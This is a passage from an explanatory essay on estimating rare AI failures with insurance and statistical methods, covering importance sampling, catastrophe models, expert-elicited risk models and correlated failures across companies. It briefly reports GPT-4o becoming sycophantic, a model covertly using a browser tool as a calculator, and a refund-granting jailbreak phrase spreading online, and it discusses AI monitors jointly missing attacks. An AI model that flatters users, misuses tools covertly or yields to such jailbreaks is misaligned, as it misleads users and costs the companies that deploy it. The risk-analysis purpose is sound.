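This is a best estimate, while the rule of three gives an upper bound. The method also gives an upper bound if the failure rates of different models follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative. Borrowing data from other models can make this bound lower or higher than the rule of three's. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% bound is 2.6 in 1,000, slightly below the rule of three's 3. After 10,000, it is 0.65 in 1,000, more than twice the rule of three's 0.3.

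Insurers can estimate k from thousands of policyholders, but an AI developer may have only a handful of earlier models. If the standard deviation in the example came from five models, an ordinary 95% interval for the variance between them would give values of k from about 240 to 5,600. The weight on the new model's 1,000 tests could then be anywhere from 0.8 down to 0.15.

The formula also assumes that the new model is typical of the group. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing two ways to predict GPT-5.4's rates, their simulated forecasts and the previous model's rates. The previous model's rate was closer in six of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but the simulated forecast was closer in eight of the eleven where it changed more.

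The measured rate of extremist content rose 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though the earlier rate was so low that it could have come from one or two cases. Users of GPT-5.1 also encountered a new kind of misbehaviour, the disguised use of a browser tool as a calculator. If an older model was never capable of a failure, counting its clean record would lower the estimated failure rate for the new model, and underestimating that rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

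Data borrowed from older models are therefore most misleading when a new model has abilities, tools or training that they lacked. They can also mislead when the grader has changed, because a difference in measurement then looks like a difference in behaviour. An evaluator can give the older data less weight in these cases, but the data don't show how much less. A later section discusses this problem for models and uses that keep changing.

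### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling gets more information from each test instead of adding data from elsewhere. Engineers use it to estimate how often structures and networks fail, and banks and insurers use it for large losses on a portfolio. The idea is to sample from a modified system in which failures are common, then correct for the modification. For a language model the estimate is

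p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The sum runs over n answers from the modified model. P(x) is the probability that the original model would give answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the modified model would give it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times on average and the modified model once in ten. If every harmful answer has become 1,000 times as likely, each one has a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 answers from the modified model will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is about 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 13% of that estimate. Ordinary sampling from the original model would need over half a million answers for the same precision, and 500 answers would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

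Gains in practice are smaller because the modification makes some harmful answers much more likely than others. Angell and colleagues tried the method on five open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it helped most when these were rare.

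They first showed why such estimates are needed by asking each model the same 313 harmful questions many times. The table gives the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer. The single answer was generated by taking the most likely word at each step, while the 10,000 answers were random samples.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
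| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and over so many samples even rare mistakes could produce much of this effect. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the questions would appear to have a harmful answer. But for Olmo, it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the questions. If its error rate was similar for all the models, it was at most about one in 50,000, so most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B was probably real.

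Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers to 26% of the questions, but by the rule of three, the probability of a harmful answer to any one of them could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if users sent one of those questions a million times, they would get about 300 harmful answers.

Rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, as an earlier section described. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling can check only the second figure. Angell and colleagues compared their method with 10,000 ordinary samples per question and left out questions where those samples contained no harmful answers. The accuracy of their estimates far below one in 10,000 is therefore largely untested.

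### How low can the estimates go?

Estimates can be very precise and still wrong if the modified model produces one type of failure too rarely. Suppose half of the one-in-10,000 risk comes from answers of type A and half from type B. The modified model produces type A once in ten answers, but type B only once in 100,000. In 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance of seeing no answers of type B. The estimate will then be about half the true value, with a small margin of error. If a type B answer does appear, its weight is 5, and the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true value. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator who runs it once can't rely on that average.

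To find out whether this happens, researchers need events whose true probability they know. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, were the first to run such a test for language models. They gave three tiny models random text and asked how often a particular word was the model's most likely next word. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

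Importance sampling over the inputs outperformed fitting a curve to the model's internal values and extrapolating, and both outperformed ordinary sampling. But the events were single words, which a developer could easily block. The rarest would also have appeared only about four times even in the large sample.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that Wu and Hilton's comparisons adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the known true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that worked and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own method usually beat the best of the older methods that extrapolate from internal values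 when the two errors counted about equally, but the older method could win when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. That bias may be acceptable in a decision about catastrophic harm.

Dorman and colleagues studied rarer outputs by estimating how often a small model trained to write children's stories produced text that was very hard to read, or to which it assigned very low probability. They sampled in ways that favoured extreme stories to different degrees, then reweighted and combined the results. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories contain, they could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. According to the conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study texts with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

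No ordinary sample can confirm a figure like that. Dorman and colleagues checked it indirectly by doubling the length of their sampling runs. Some estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude. A later comparison in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) found that the method produced no examples of events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000.

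Yang and colleagues tested their version of importance sampling on more than 300 events with independently measured probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, whether certain words appeared, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in ten million. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. This is the best evidence so far that the approach can work at such low probabilities, but it comes from simple events and models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. The method also still needs a separate signal that points towards the failure.

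These forms of importance sampling need access to the model's weights or probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues use a related technique that needs only the model's answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, so that one in 10,000 becomes, for example, four successive steps of one in ten. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

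### When doubt about the tail dominates

Sparse data cause a worse problem for estimating the severity of failures than their frequency, because the average loss can depend mainly on the part of the tail that nobody has observed. The fire insurer in an earlier section had 100 large claims and estimated the shape of the tail, ξ, at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.15. At ξ = 0.5, the average claim above $1 million is $3 million. At ξ = 1, only 3.3 standard errors higher, the average is infinite. If the error is roughly normal, there is about a one in 2,300 chance that ξ is 1 or more. Even that small chance makes the expected loss infinite if the insurer averages over all possible values of ξ instead of using the best estimate.

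The economist Martin Weitzman made a general argument of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and called the result the dismal theorem. He asked how much people today should give up for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. The argument has four steps:

1. The future growth of consumption, Y, follows a normal distribution, but people have to estimate its spread from a limited number of past observations.
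2. Once they allow for their doubt about the spread, the distribution they should use for Y is no longer normal. It is a Student's t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of Y.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who are poorer. In Weitzman's model its value is proportional to e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk, so it rises exponentially as Y falls.
4. The exponential rise outpaces the power-law decline, so the expected value is infinite.

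More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough.

A simpler example shows how a small doubt about a standard deviation can dominate the average loss. Suppose a loss is e^Y million dollars, where Y is normal with mean 0. If Y's standard deviation is 1, the average loss is $1.65 million. If there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is 5 instead, the average loss is $2.7 billion, and almost all of that comes from the 1% chance.

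The most common objection to the theorem's infinite result is that real losses, and the value people place on avoiding them, have limits. William Nordhaus argued in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only when very heavy tails are combined with very strong aversion to risk. People accept small chances of death for modest benefits, so they don't behave as though even their own death were infinitely bad.

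*Cost–Benefit Analysis Under Uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange, 2014) objects that an infinite value for the first small transfer to the future doesn't justify unlimited spending, because once people have guaranteed the future a modest amount, guaranteeing more has finite value. The theorem's reasoning also seems too broad, since it would apply equally to asteroids, pandemics and any other danger with a poorly known tail, and society can't spend everything it has on each. Finally, the result depends on initial beliefs about the spread, and someone who rules out extreme values from the start gets a finite answer.

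These objections rule out an infinite average, but the finite average still depends on where the ceiling is, as it did for the heavy-tailed losses in an earlier section. In the example, the average is $2.9 million if the loss is capped at $1 billion and $64 million if it is capped at $1 trillion. Weitzman made the same point in reply to the objection.

For the worst harms from AI, a single expected loss is therefore a weak basis for a release decision. Limiting the probability that harm exceeds some intolerable level avoids the need to choose a ceiling on losses. Someone still has to estimate that probability, and if the limit is lower than tests can verify, the estimate will rest partly on expert judgement.

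## What would a catastrophe model of AI harm contain?

Property insurers also have to combine sparse data with expert judgement, and they use catastrophe models to do this for hurricanes and earthquakes. Such a model splits a hard question, how often disasters could happen and how much they could cost, into smaller ones that meteorologists, engineers and accountants can answer separately. Several groups have tried to build something similar for AI.

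### Five modules and a curve

Most catastrophe models have five modules. The table follows one simulated hurricane and one insured house through them, with invented figures.

| Module | Contents | One storm, one house |
|---|---|---|
| Event catalogue | Possible storms, each with a track, a strength and a yearly rate | A storm with a rate of 0.002 a year |
| Intensity | The wind speed each storm would bring to each place | Gusts of 50 metres a second |
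| Exposure | The insured buildings, with their location, construction and value | A wooden house worth $300,000 |
| Vulnerability | The average damage at each wind speed, as a share of value | 10%, or $30,000 |
| Financial terms | Deductibles, limits and reinsurance | A $5,000 deductible, so the insurer pays $25,000 |

The computer repeats this for every storm and every insured building. The average annual loss is the sum of each storm's annual rate times its total loss, over all storms in the catalogue. If the storm in the table, with a rate of 0.002 a year, would cost the insurer $800 million, it adds $1.6 million to the average annual loss.

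To see the bad years as well as the average, modellers rank the storms by loss and add up their annual rates, starting with the largest loss. The resulting exceedance curve gives the annual rate of events that cost at least a given amount. If storms that cost $800 million or more have a combined rate of 0.01 a year, a loss of at least that size has a return period of 100 years.

Meteorologists use physics as well as the historical record to simulate tens of thousands of storms for the catalogue, so it includes many that nobody has experienced. A model can also simulate a familiar kind of storm hitting a suburb built since the last one struck, which an insurer can't do by extrapolating from old claims.

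Most insurers paid little attention to these models until Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992. Many had set their prices by averaging claims from the previous few decades, when Florida had few severe storms and its coast was being heavily built up. Within hours of landfall, the modelling company AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, which many in the industry thought absurd. The losses came to about $15 billion, and around ten insurers failed.

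Later disasters exposed gaps in the models. The 1994 Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on a fault that nobody had mapped. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, much of the damage came from failed levees, which the wind models didn't cover. In 2011, an earthquake off Japan was stronger than official hazard maps had allowed for on that part of the coast, and it set off a tsunami, a hazard that most models left out. Later that year, floods in Thailand stopped factories that supplied car and computer makers around the world. Few insurers had modelled the flood risk there.

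A missing event is harder to detect than a wrong rate, because reviewers can see the rate in the catalogue and question it. The missing event adds nothing to the estimated loss, and nobody can tell from the output that it was left out.

### Disasters without a probability

When nobody trusts any estimate of how often a disaster will happen, regulators and markets sometimes prescribe a scenario and ask insurers only what it would cost. Lloyd's of London does this with a set of "realistic disaster scenarios". Carpenter and colleagues quote another example, from the US Treasury's annual collection of data on terrorism insurance. The 2024 request describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specifies the wind direction and the contaminated area, and each insurer must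 estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs, but not the probability of the attack.

This kind of exercise shows whether an insurer has too much exposure in one place. It is a catastrophe model with a single event and no rate, so it can't produce an average loss or an exceedance curve. But a regulator could ask for the cost of, say, a two-day failure of a widely used AI model before anyone agrees on the probability of that failure.

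### A three-event table for AI

A very small catastrophe model of AI harm might contain three events. The rates and losses are invented.

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Share of average annual loss | Return period of a loss this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's software agent corrupts its customers' records | 0.1 | $10 million | $1 million | 8 years |
| A popular model fails at many companies | 0.02 | $500 million | $10 million | 48 years |
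| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid | 0.001 | $20 billion | $20 million | 1,000 years |

The average annual loss is $31 million, and about two-thirds of it comes from the third event, which nobody has seen. If the true rate of that event is a tenth of the estimate, the average falls to $13 million, and if it is ten times the estimate, the average rises to $211 million. A tenfold error in the first event's rate would add at most $9 million, and a few decades of records would probably be enough to detect it.

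We can learn almost nothing about the third rate from observation. By the rule of three, ten years without such an attack rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, which is 300 times the assumed rate.

Value at risk can stay the same as the assumed rate changes, then jump. At the 99.5% level that European insurers use, it is $500 million with the assumed rate or one ten times lower, but $20 billion with a rate ten times higher.

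According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers use "catastrophe" for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while many people in AI policy use it for harm to society as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, set the financial threshold for a catastrophic outcome at $100 billion and classed losses from $100 million to $10 billion as severe. The second event in the table is therefore a catastrophe to an insurer but not on the survey's scale, and the third falls between the survey's two categories, in the gap from $10 billion to $100 billion.

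### CyberCube's event families

CyberCube, which sells cyber-risk models to insurers, has published the most direct attempt at an AI event catalogue. It has a commercial interest in persuading insurers that AI is a distinct risk that needs new models. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum start with the four parts of an event in CyberCube's existing cyber catalogue: an attacker, a method, a technology on which many firms depend, and the resulting losses. They argue that AI can be any of these parts, and that it can also cause harm by giving a wrong answer, even when there is no attacker and nothing has broken.

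The I2T2 framework sorts AI risk into four dimensions: information, intelligence, tactics and the technology stack. These contain six families of events, and the table gives one of the framework's example incidents for each family.

| Family | Example | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure from a model's design | Authors sue Anthropic over pirated books in its training data | $1.5 billion settlement |
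| Bad output that a person then uses | Deloitte Australia delivers a report with invented citations | Partial refund on a report that cost about A$440,000 |
| Bad decision by the AI itself | An Air Canada chatbot offers a refund that doesn't exist | The refund |
| Physical harm | A driver using Tesla's driver-assistance system causes a fatal crash | $243 million verdict |
| Attacks that use or exploit AI | Fraudsters imitate colleagues on a video call at the engineering firm Arup | $25.6 million |
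| Failure in the AI supply chain | Claude Fable 5 is unavailable for several weeks in 2026 | None given |

The families can help an insurer check which of its policies might have to pay out. They fill only part of the first module, because Laux and colleagues give no event rates, modelled losses or exceedance curve. None of the incidents with a reported cost hit many companies at once. There is no loss figure for supply-chain failure, which Laux and colleagues consider among the most systemic families.

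Some events could also belong to more than one family. If an attacker tricks a payment agent into sending money abroad, that is both a bad decision and an attack. A modeller who gave each family its own rate could count such events twice.

The most informative part is about exposure. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for, which tools the model can use, or whether it assists employees or replaces them. A hurricane modeller with similar gaps would know which streets had houses, but not whether the houses were made of wood or concrete. Laux and colleagues expect questionnaires to go out of date quickly, and conclude that insurers will need repeated access to information from inside the company.

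### From a benchmark score to a dollar loss

The research organisation SaferAI has gone furthest in quantifying AI harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind this work. It treats a model's score on a test of dangerous skills as an input to a risk estimate, since the harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what happens next.

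Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without useful AI, from incident data and case studies.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help.
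5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For a cyberattack, the central formula is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. If an attacker gets into a network 40% of the time, then spreads through it 50% of the time, then locks the files 25% of the time, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per success by half each, the expected damage would be about five times as large.

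In catastrophe-model terms, the numbers of attackers and attempts determine the event rate. The chance of success is a kind of vulnerability, since it describes how well defences hold. The damage figure combines exposure with the rest of vulnerability. The method has no financial terms because it counts total economic damage, whoever pays for it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For the scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. A full set was 50 estimates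 a round, one for each of ten quantities at each of five difficulty levels.

Repeating that process for the other eight scenarios was too much work, so the researchers instead used five simulated experts, each one Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional profile. The computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values together. It repeated this many times.

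In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall came from how they stated their uncertainty. The method calculates an average for each unbounded quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values:

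average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose that without AI, the damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.1 million to $10 million, with an average of $2.35 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI, the damage is most likely $1.2 million and could range from $0.5 million to $2 million, which gives an average of $1.22 million. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by nearly half because the expert's range leaves out losses above $2 million.

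The output also differs from an exceedance curve because it describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, whereas an exceedance curve describes how damage varies from year to year. In the three-event table, someone who knew all three rates exactly would be certain that the average was $31 million, even though 89% of years would bring no loss and about one in a thousand would bring $20 billion. If 10% of the results from SaferAI's simulation are above $1 billion, there is a 10% chance that the average yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. The chance that damage in a single year exceeds $1 billion could be much higher or lower.

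Murray and colleagues say this approach probably underestimates the total when losses have heavy tails, and they recommend modelling the tails separately. Two other simplifications raise the estimates. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond with new defences.

### Storytellers and underwriters

SaferAI's scenarios mostly resemble past attacks, while Carpenter and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that haven't happened and propose a procedure for adding them to the catalogue. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. The agency adds the result to its running total, publishes both, and starts on another. One of their examples is a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York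 subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars.

They divide all possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. In each of the first two groups, events of type k arrive at random at a constant average rate λ_k, and each causes an independent loss with average ξ_k. This is a compound Poisson process, as in the motor insurance example. The estimated average annual loss is

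Σ λ_k ξ_k

summed over every observed and imagined type. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, so its rate and loss enter the sum.

In the three-event table, an analyst who never thought of the attack on the power grid would estimate an expected loss of $11 million instead of $31 million. The analyst would underestimate the standard deviation of the yearly loss by even more, putting it at about $71 million instead of $636 million. If analysts who don't write scenarios still have a one in four chance of thinking of the attack, their estimates of the expected loss will be $15 million too low on average.

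Carpenter and colleagues want to separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can be sceptical. To make an impression, a writer might raise the damage in the third event from $20 billion to $200 billion. If the underwriters leave the rate at 0.001, the average annual loss rises to $211 million. If they decide that a disaster ten times as large is also ten times as rare, it stays at $31 million. In the formal model, separation helps against inflated stories only if the underwriters cut their rate fast enough as the stories become more extreme. Underwriters might find it difficult to do this for stories they had helped to write.

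This reasoning is plausible, but the paper assumes the independence instead of testing it. It also proposes that the two activities inform and refine each other over repeated rounds, which would gradually weaken that independence. And it assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If they all overestimate AI disasters, or all dismiss them, adding scenarios will not reduce the bias.

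The loss in a detailed story is easier to estimate, because the underwriters know how many people were on the trains. But the probability of that exact attack on that exact morning is practically zero, even though extra detail tends to make a story feel more likely. The sum should use the rate of all similar attacks, with no overlap between types. The underwriters would have to decide how wide a class of attacks each story represents, and that choice could easily change the rate by a factor of ten.

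Carpenter and colleagues don't report a trial of the process or estimates for any AI scenario. They suggest that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

### How complete is the list?

SaferAI's types of attacker, target and method combine into 560 possible scenarios. Murray and colleagues favoured historically common ones, and argue that novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of the number of attacks, but a catalogue of common events can cover nearly all the attacks in a typical year and still miss most of the expected harm. In the three-event table, the attack on the power grid accounts for less than 1% of events and about 65% of the average loss.

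Scenario writing deals with this more directly, but it can't show how many kinds of catastrophe remain unimagined. Two teams could estimate that number roughly by writing lists separately. If each team listed 20 kinds of event and ten appeared on both lists, the tagging method biologists use to count fish would give an estimate of about 40 kinds in all, ten of them on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, since people who have read the same papers tend to think of the same disasters.

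### How good are the experts?

An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophes, because there have been too few. SaferAI did a weaker check, testing whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 among the nine experts, with an average of 0.38, so some of them seemed to take little account of how much their estimates differed from the group's. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

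Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to an expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can recognise a badly wrong figure for familiar kinds of attack. However, the test had only one reviewer and didn't involve any predictions about AI.

Risks are harder to estimate in biology than in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports and catalogued software flaws, while experts on biological weapons have to reason mostly about attacks that have never occurred. A panel also needs experts on both weapons and defences, and few of them are likely to know much about AI.

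Skilled groups disagree widely about how likely the largest harms are. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, spent months exchanging arguments. Afterward, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

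### How far do rival models disagree?

SaferAI's human and simulated experts worked on the same ransomware scenario, so we can compare two versions of one model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Errors compound when estimates are multiplied, so two factors that are each 70% too low make the total too low by a factor of about 11. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

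Neither group is obviously right. The simulated experts agreed more closely than the human experts did, but all five were copies of one language model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Among the humans, a few very high estimates dominated the result, and the average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. All the experts for the other eight scenarios were simulated, so those totals may also be too low.

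Hurricane models also disagree, despite more than a century of storm records. In 2011, the modelling company RMS released a new version of its US hurricane model that raised some insurers' estimated losses by more than half for the same buildings. A tenfold disagreement about AI is the same kind of problem, though much worse.

### What could test such a model?

Engineers can test each part of a hurricane model separately. They compare simulated winds with weather station measurements, and predicted damage with insurance claims after each storm. Estimates for the rarest storms remain uncertain, but those storms follow the same physics as ordinary ones and damage buildings in the same ways, so data from ordinary storms is also evidence about rare ones.

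Researchers can check parts of a model of AI harm in similar ways. They can run controlled trials in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, and Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions for such trials in advance. One of their ransomware models predicts a large rise in attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. Security companies should be able to see whether that happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't increase, something in the model is wrong.

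The comparison will be hard to interpret because AI systems improve, defenders adapt and attackers choose new targets at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that developers' status pages and published accounts of incidents give some evidence of how often a widely used model fails. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests calibrating AI catastrophe models on cloud outages and faulty software updates, and describes this as the only option for now. These sources could improve the first two rows of the three-event table, but they do little for the third unless a power-grid attack depends on the same steps as smaller attacks that people have measured. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, still lists validation and updating as unresolved.

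### Is a bad number better than no number?

SaferAI defends explicit estimates mainly on the grounds that people can dispute them. No later event could disprove a developer's claim that a model "significantly" increases the risk of cyberattacks. But if the developer publishes figures for the rate of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they cause, a critic can identify the one that seems mistaken, and the developer can correct it without starting again. Hurricane models improved in roughly this way after each disaster that exposed errors in them.

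The objection is that readers will trust a number more than its inputs justify. A figure of $31 million a year looks like a measurement, and a reader who sees it in a summary may never learn that two-thirds of it depends on a guess. This is hard to avoid. In SaferAI's own work, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they also hope such models will help companies decide whether to release AI systems and help regulators set limits on risk.

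Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for preventing unacceptable outcomes. A nuclear plant, for example, needs certain backup systems whatever its estimated accident rate. Touzet and colleagues doubt that AI developers can yet offer equally firm guarantees, because nobody understands the inner workings of current models well enough.

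A rough model can still show what a decision depends on. Suppose a developer can afford one of two safeguards. One would halve the rate of the $500 million failure, and the other the rate of the $20 billion attack. With the rates in the table, the first saves $5 million a year on average and the second saves $10 million. If the attack is ten times rarer than assumed, the second saves only $1 million and the first is the better choice. If it is ten times more common, the second saves $100 million. The model can't determine which safeguard to buy, but it shows the developer and its critics that their disagreement is about the rate of the attack.

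## What happens when many copies of one model fail together?

One event in the three-event catastrophe model was a popular AI model failing at many companies, with an invented loss of $500 million. The real loss would depend on how many companies were affected at once, which depends on how closely failures at different companies are linked.

### How correlation limits pooling

The motor insurer's margin could shrink as it covered more cars because its claims were independent. Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two losses move together. It is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that always rise and fall in step. If N risks each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is

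σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. On average, ten will fail. The standard deviation is about 3 failures if the companies are independent, and about 22 if the correlation between any two companies' failures (ρ) is 0.05. With that correlation, 1,000 companies spread risk about as well as 20 independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. With a million companies, the standard deviation would fall from 31% of the expected number of failures to 1% if failures are independent, but only from 225% to 222% if they are correlated.

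A correlation this low raises the chance that two particular companies both fail in the same year from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. Nobody could detect that difference by watching two companies.

### Same correlation, different tails

Even a correct figure for ρ is a poor guide to the worst case. In portfolio A, all 1,000 companies fail together in one year out of 2,000 on average. In other years, each fails independently with a probability of just under 1%. In portfolio B, one year in six is bad, and each company then has a 6% chance of failing, independently of the others. No companies fail in the remaining years.

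| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between companies | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| VaR at 95% | 15 | 64 |
| Expected shortfall at 99.9% | About 510 | About 80 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 2,000 | Practically zero |

At the 95% level, B looks much worse. Twenty years of records would probably also make B look worse, since there is a 99% chance that they would include no total failure in A. Only a measure taken much further into the tail shows that A is the more dangerous portfolio.

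The difference between them is a matter of tail dependence, the tendency of two risks to suffer their extreme losses together. For two continuous losses, it is the chance that one exceeds a very high percentile of its own distribution, given that the other has exceeded the same percentile of its own. Statisticians model this with a copula, a function C that joins two separate distributions into a joint one:

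P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y))

The Gaussian copula models the dependence between losses using the normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, if one of two losses exceeds its 99th percentile, the other has a 13% chance of exceeding its own. That chance is 5% at the 99.9th percentile and 2% at the 99.99th, and it approaches zero at higher percentiles. Under a Student's t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, it levels off at about 25%. The choice of copula may have little effect on loss estimates for ordinary years but a very large effect on those for the worst years.

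Lenders have the same problem with borrowers who default together. Frey and McNeil found that the way a credit model links defaults matters at least as much to the total loss as each borrower's own chance of default, and that small changes to the links can greatly change the probability of very large losses. Most AI evaluations measure only how likely a single copy is to fail, which corresponds to each borrower's own chance of default.

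Engineers often model the shared cause directly. In the beta-factor model, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies to AI auditors, β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. If β is 10%, about 0.11% do, and adding monitors with the same common cause cannot bring the figure below 0.1%. Portfolio A is a model of this kind with a β of 5%. The paper warns that even reviewers with no shared component can miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone.

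### A flaw and a trigger

Copies of a model share all its flaws, but a shared flaw doesn't make them fail at the same time. Suppose a certain phrasing gets a customer-service model to grant refunds it should refuse. If customers find the phrasing by chance, the companies that use the model have small losses at different times, and pooling works well. If somebody posts it on a popular forum, those companies may all lose money in the same week.

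*Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists many possible triggers for simultaneous failures, including cloud outages, faulty updates and newly discovered jailbreaks. In 2025, for example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, many users found it sycophantic, and the company reversed the change about a week later. One court ruling can also expand the liability of many companies that have nothing technical in common. Even without a flaw, when a provider retires a model, every business that depends on it has to change at once.

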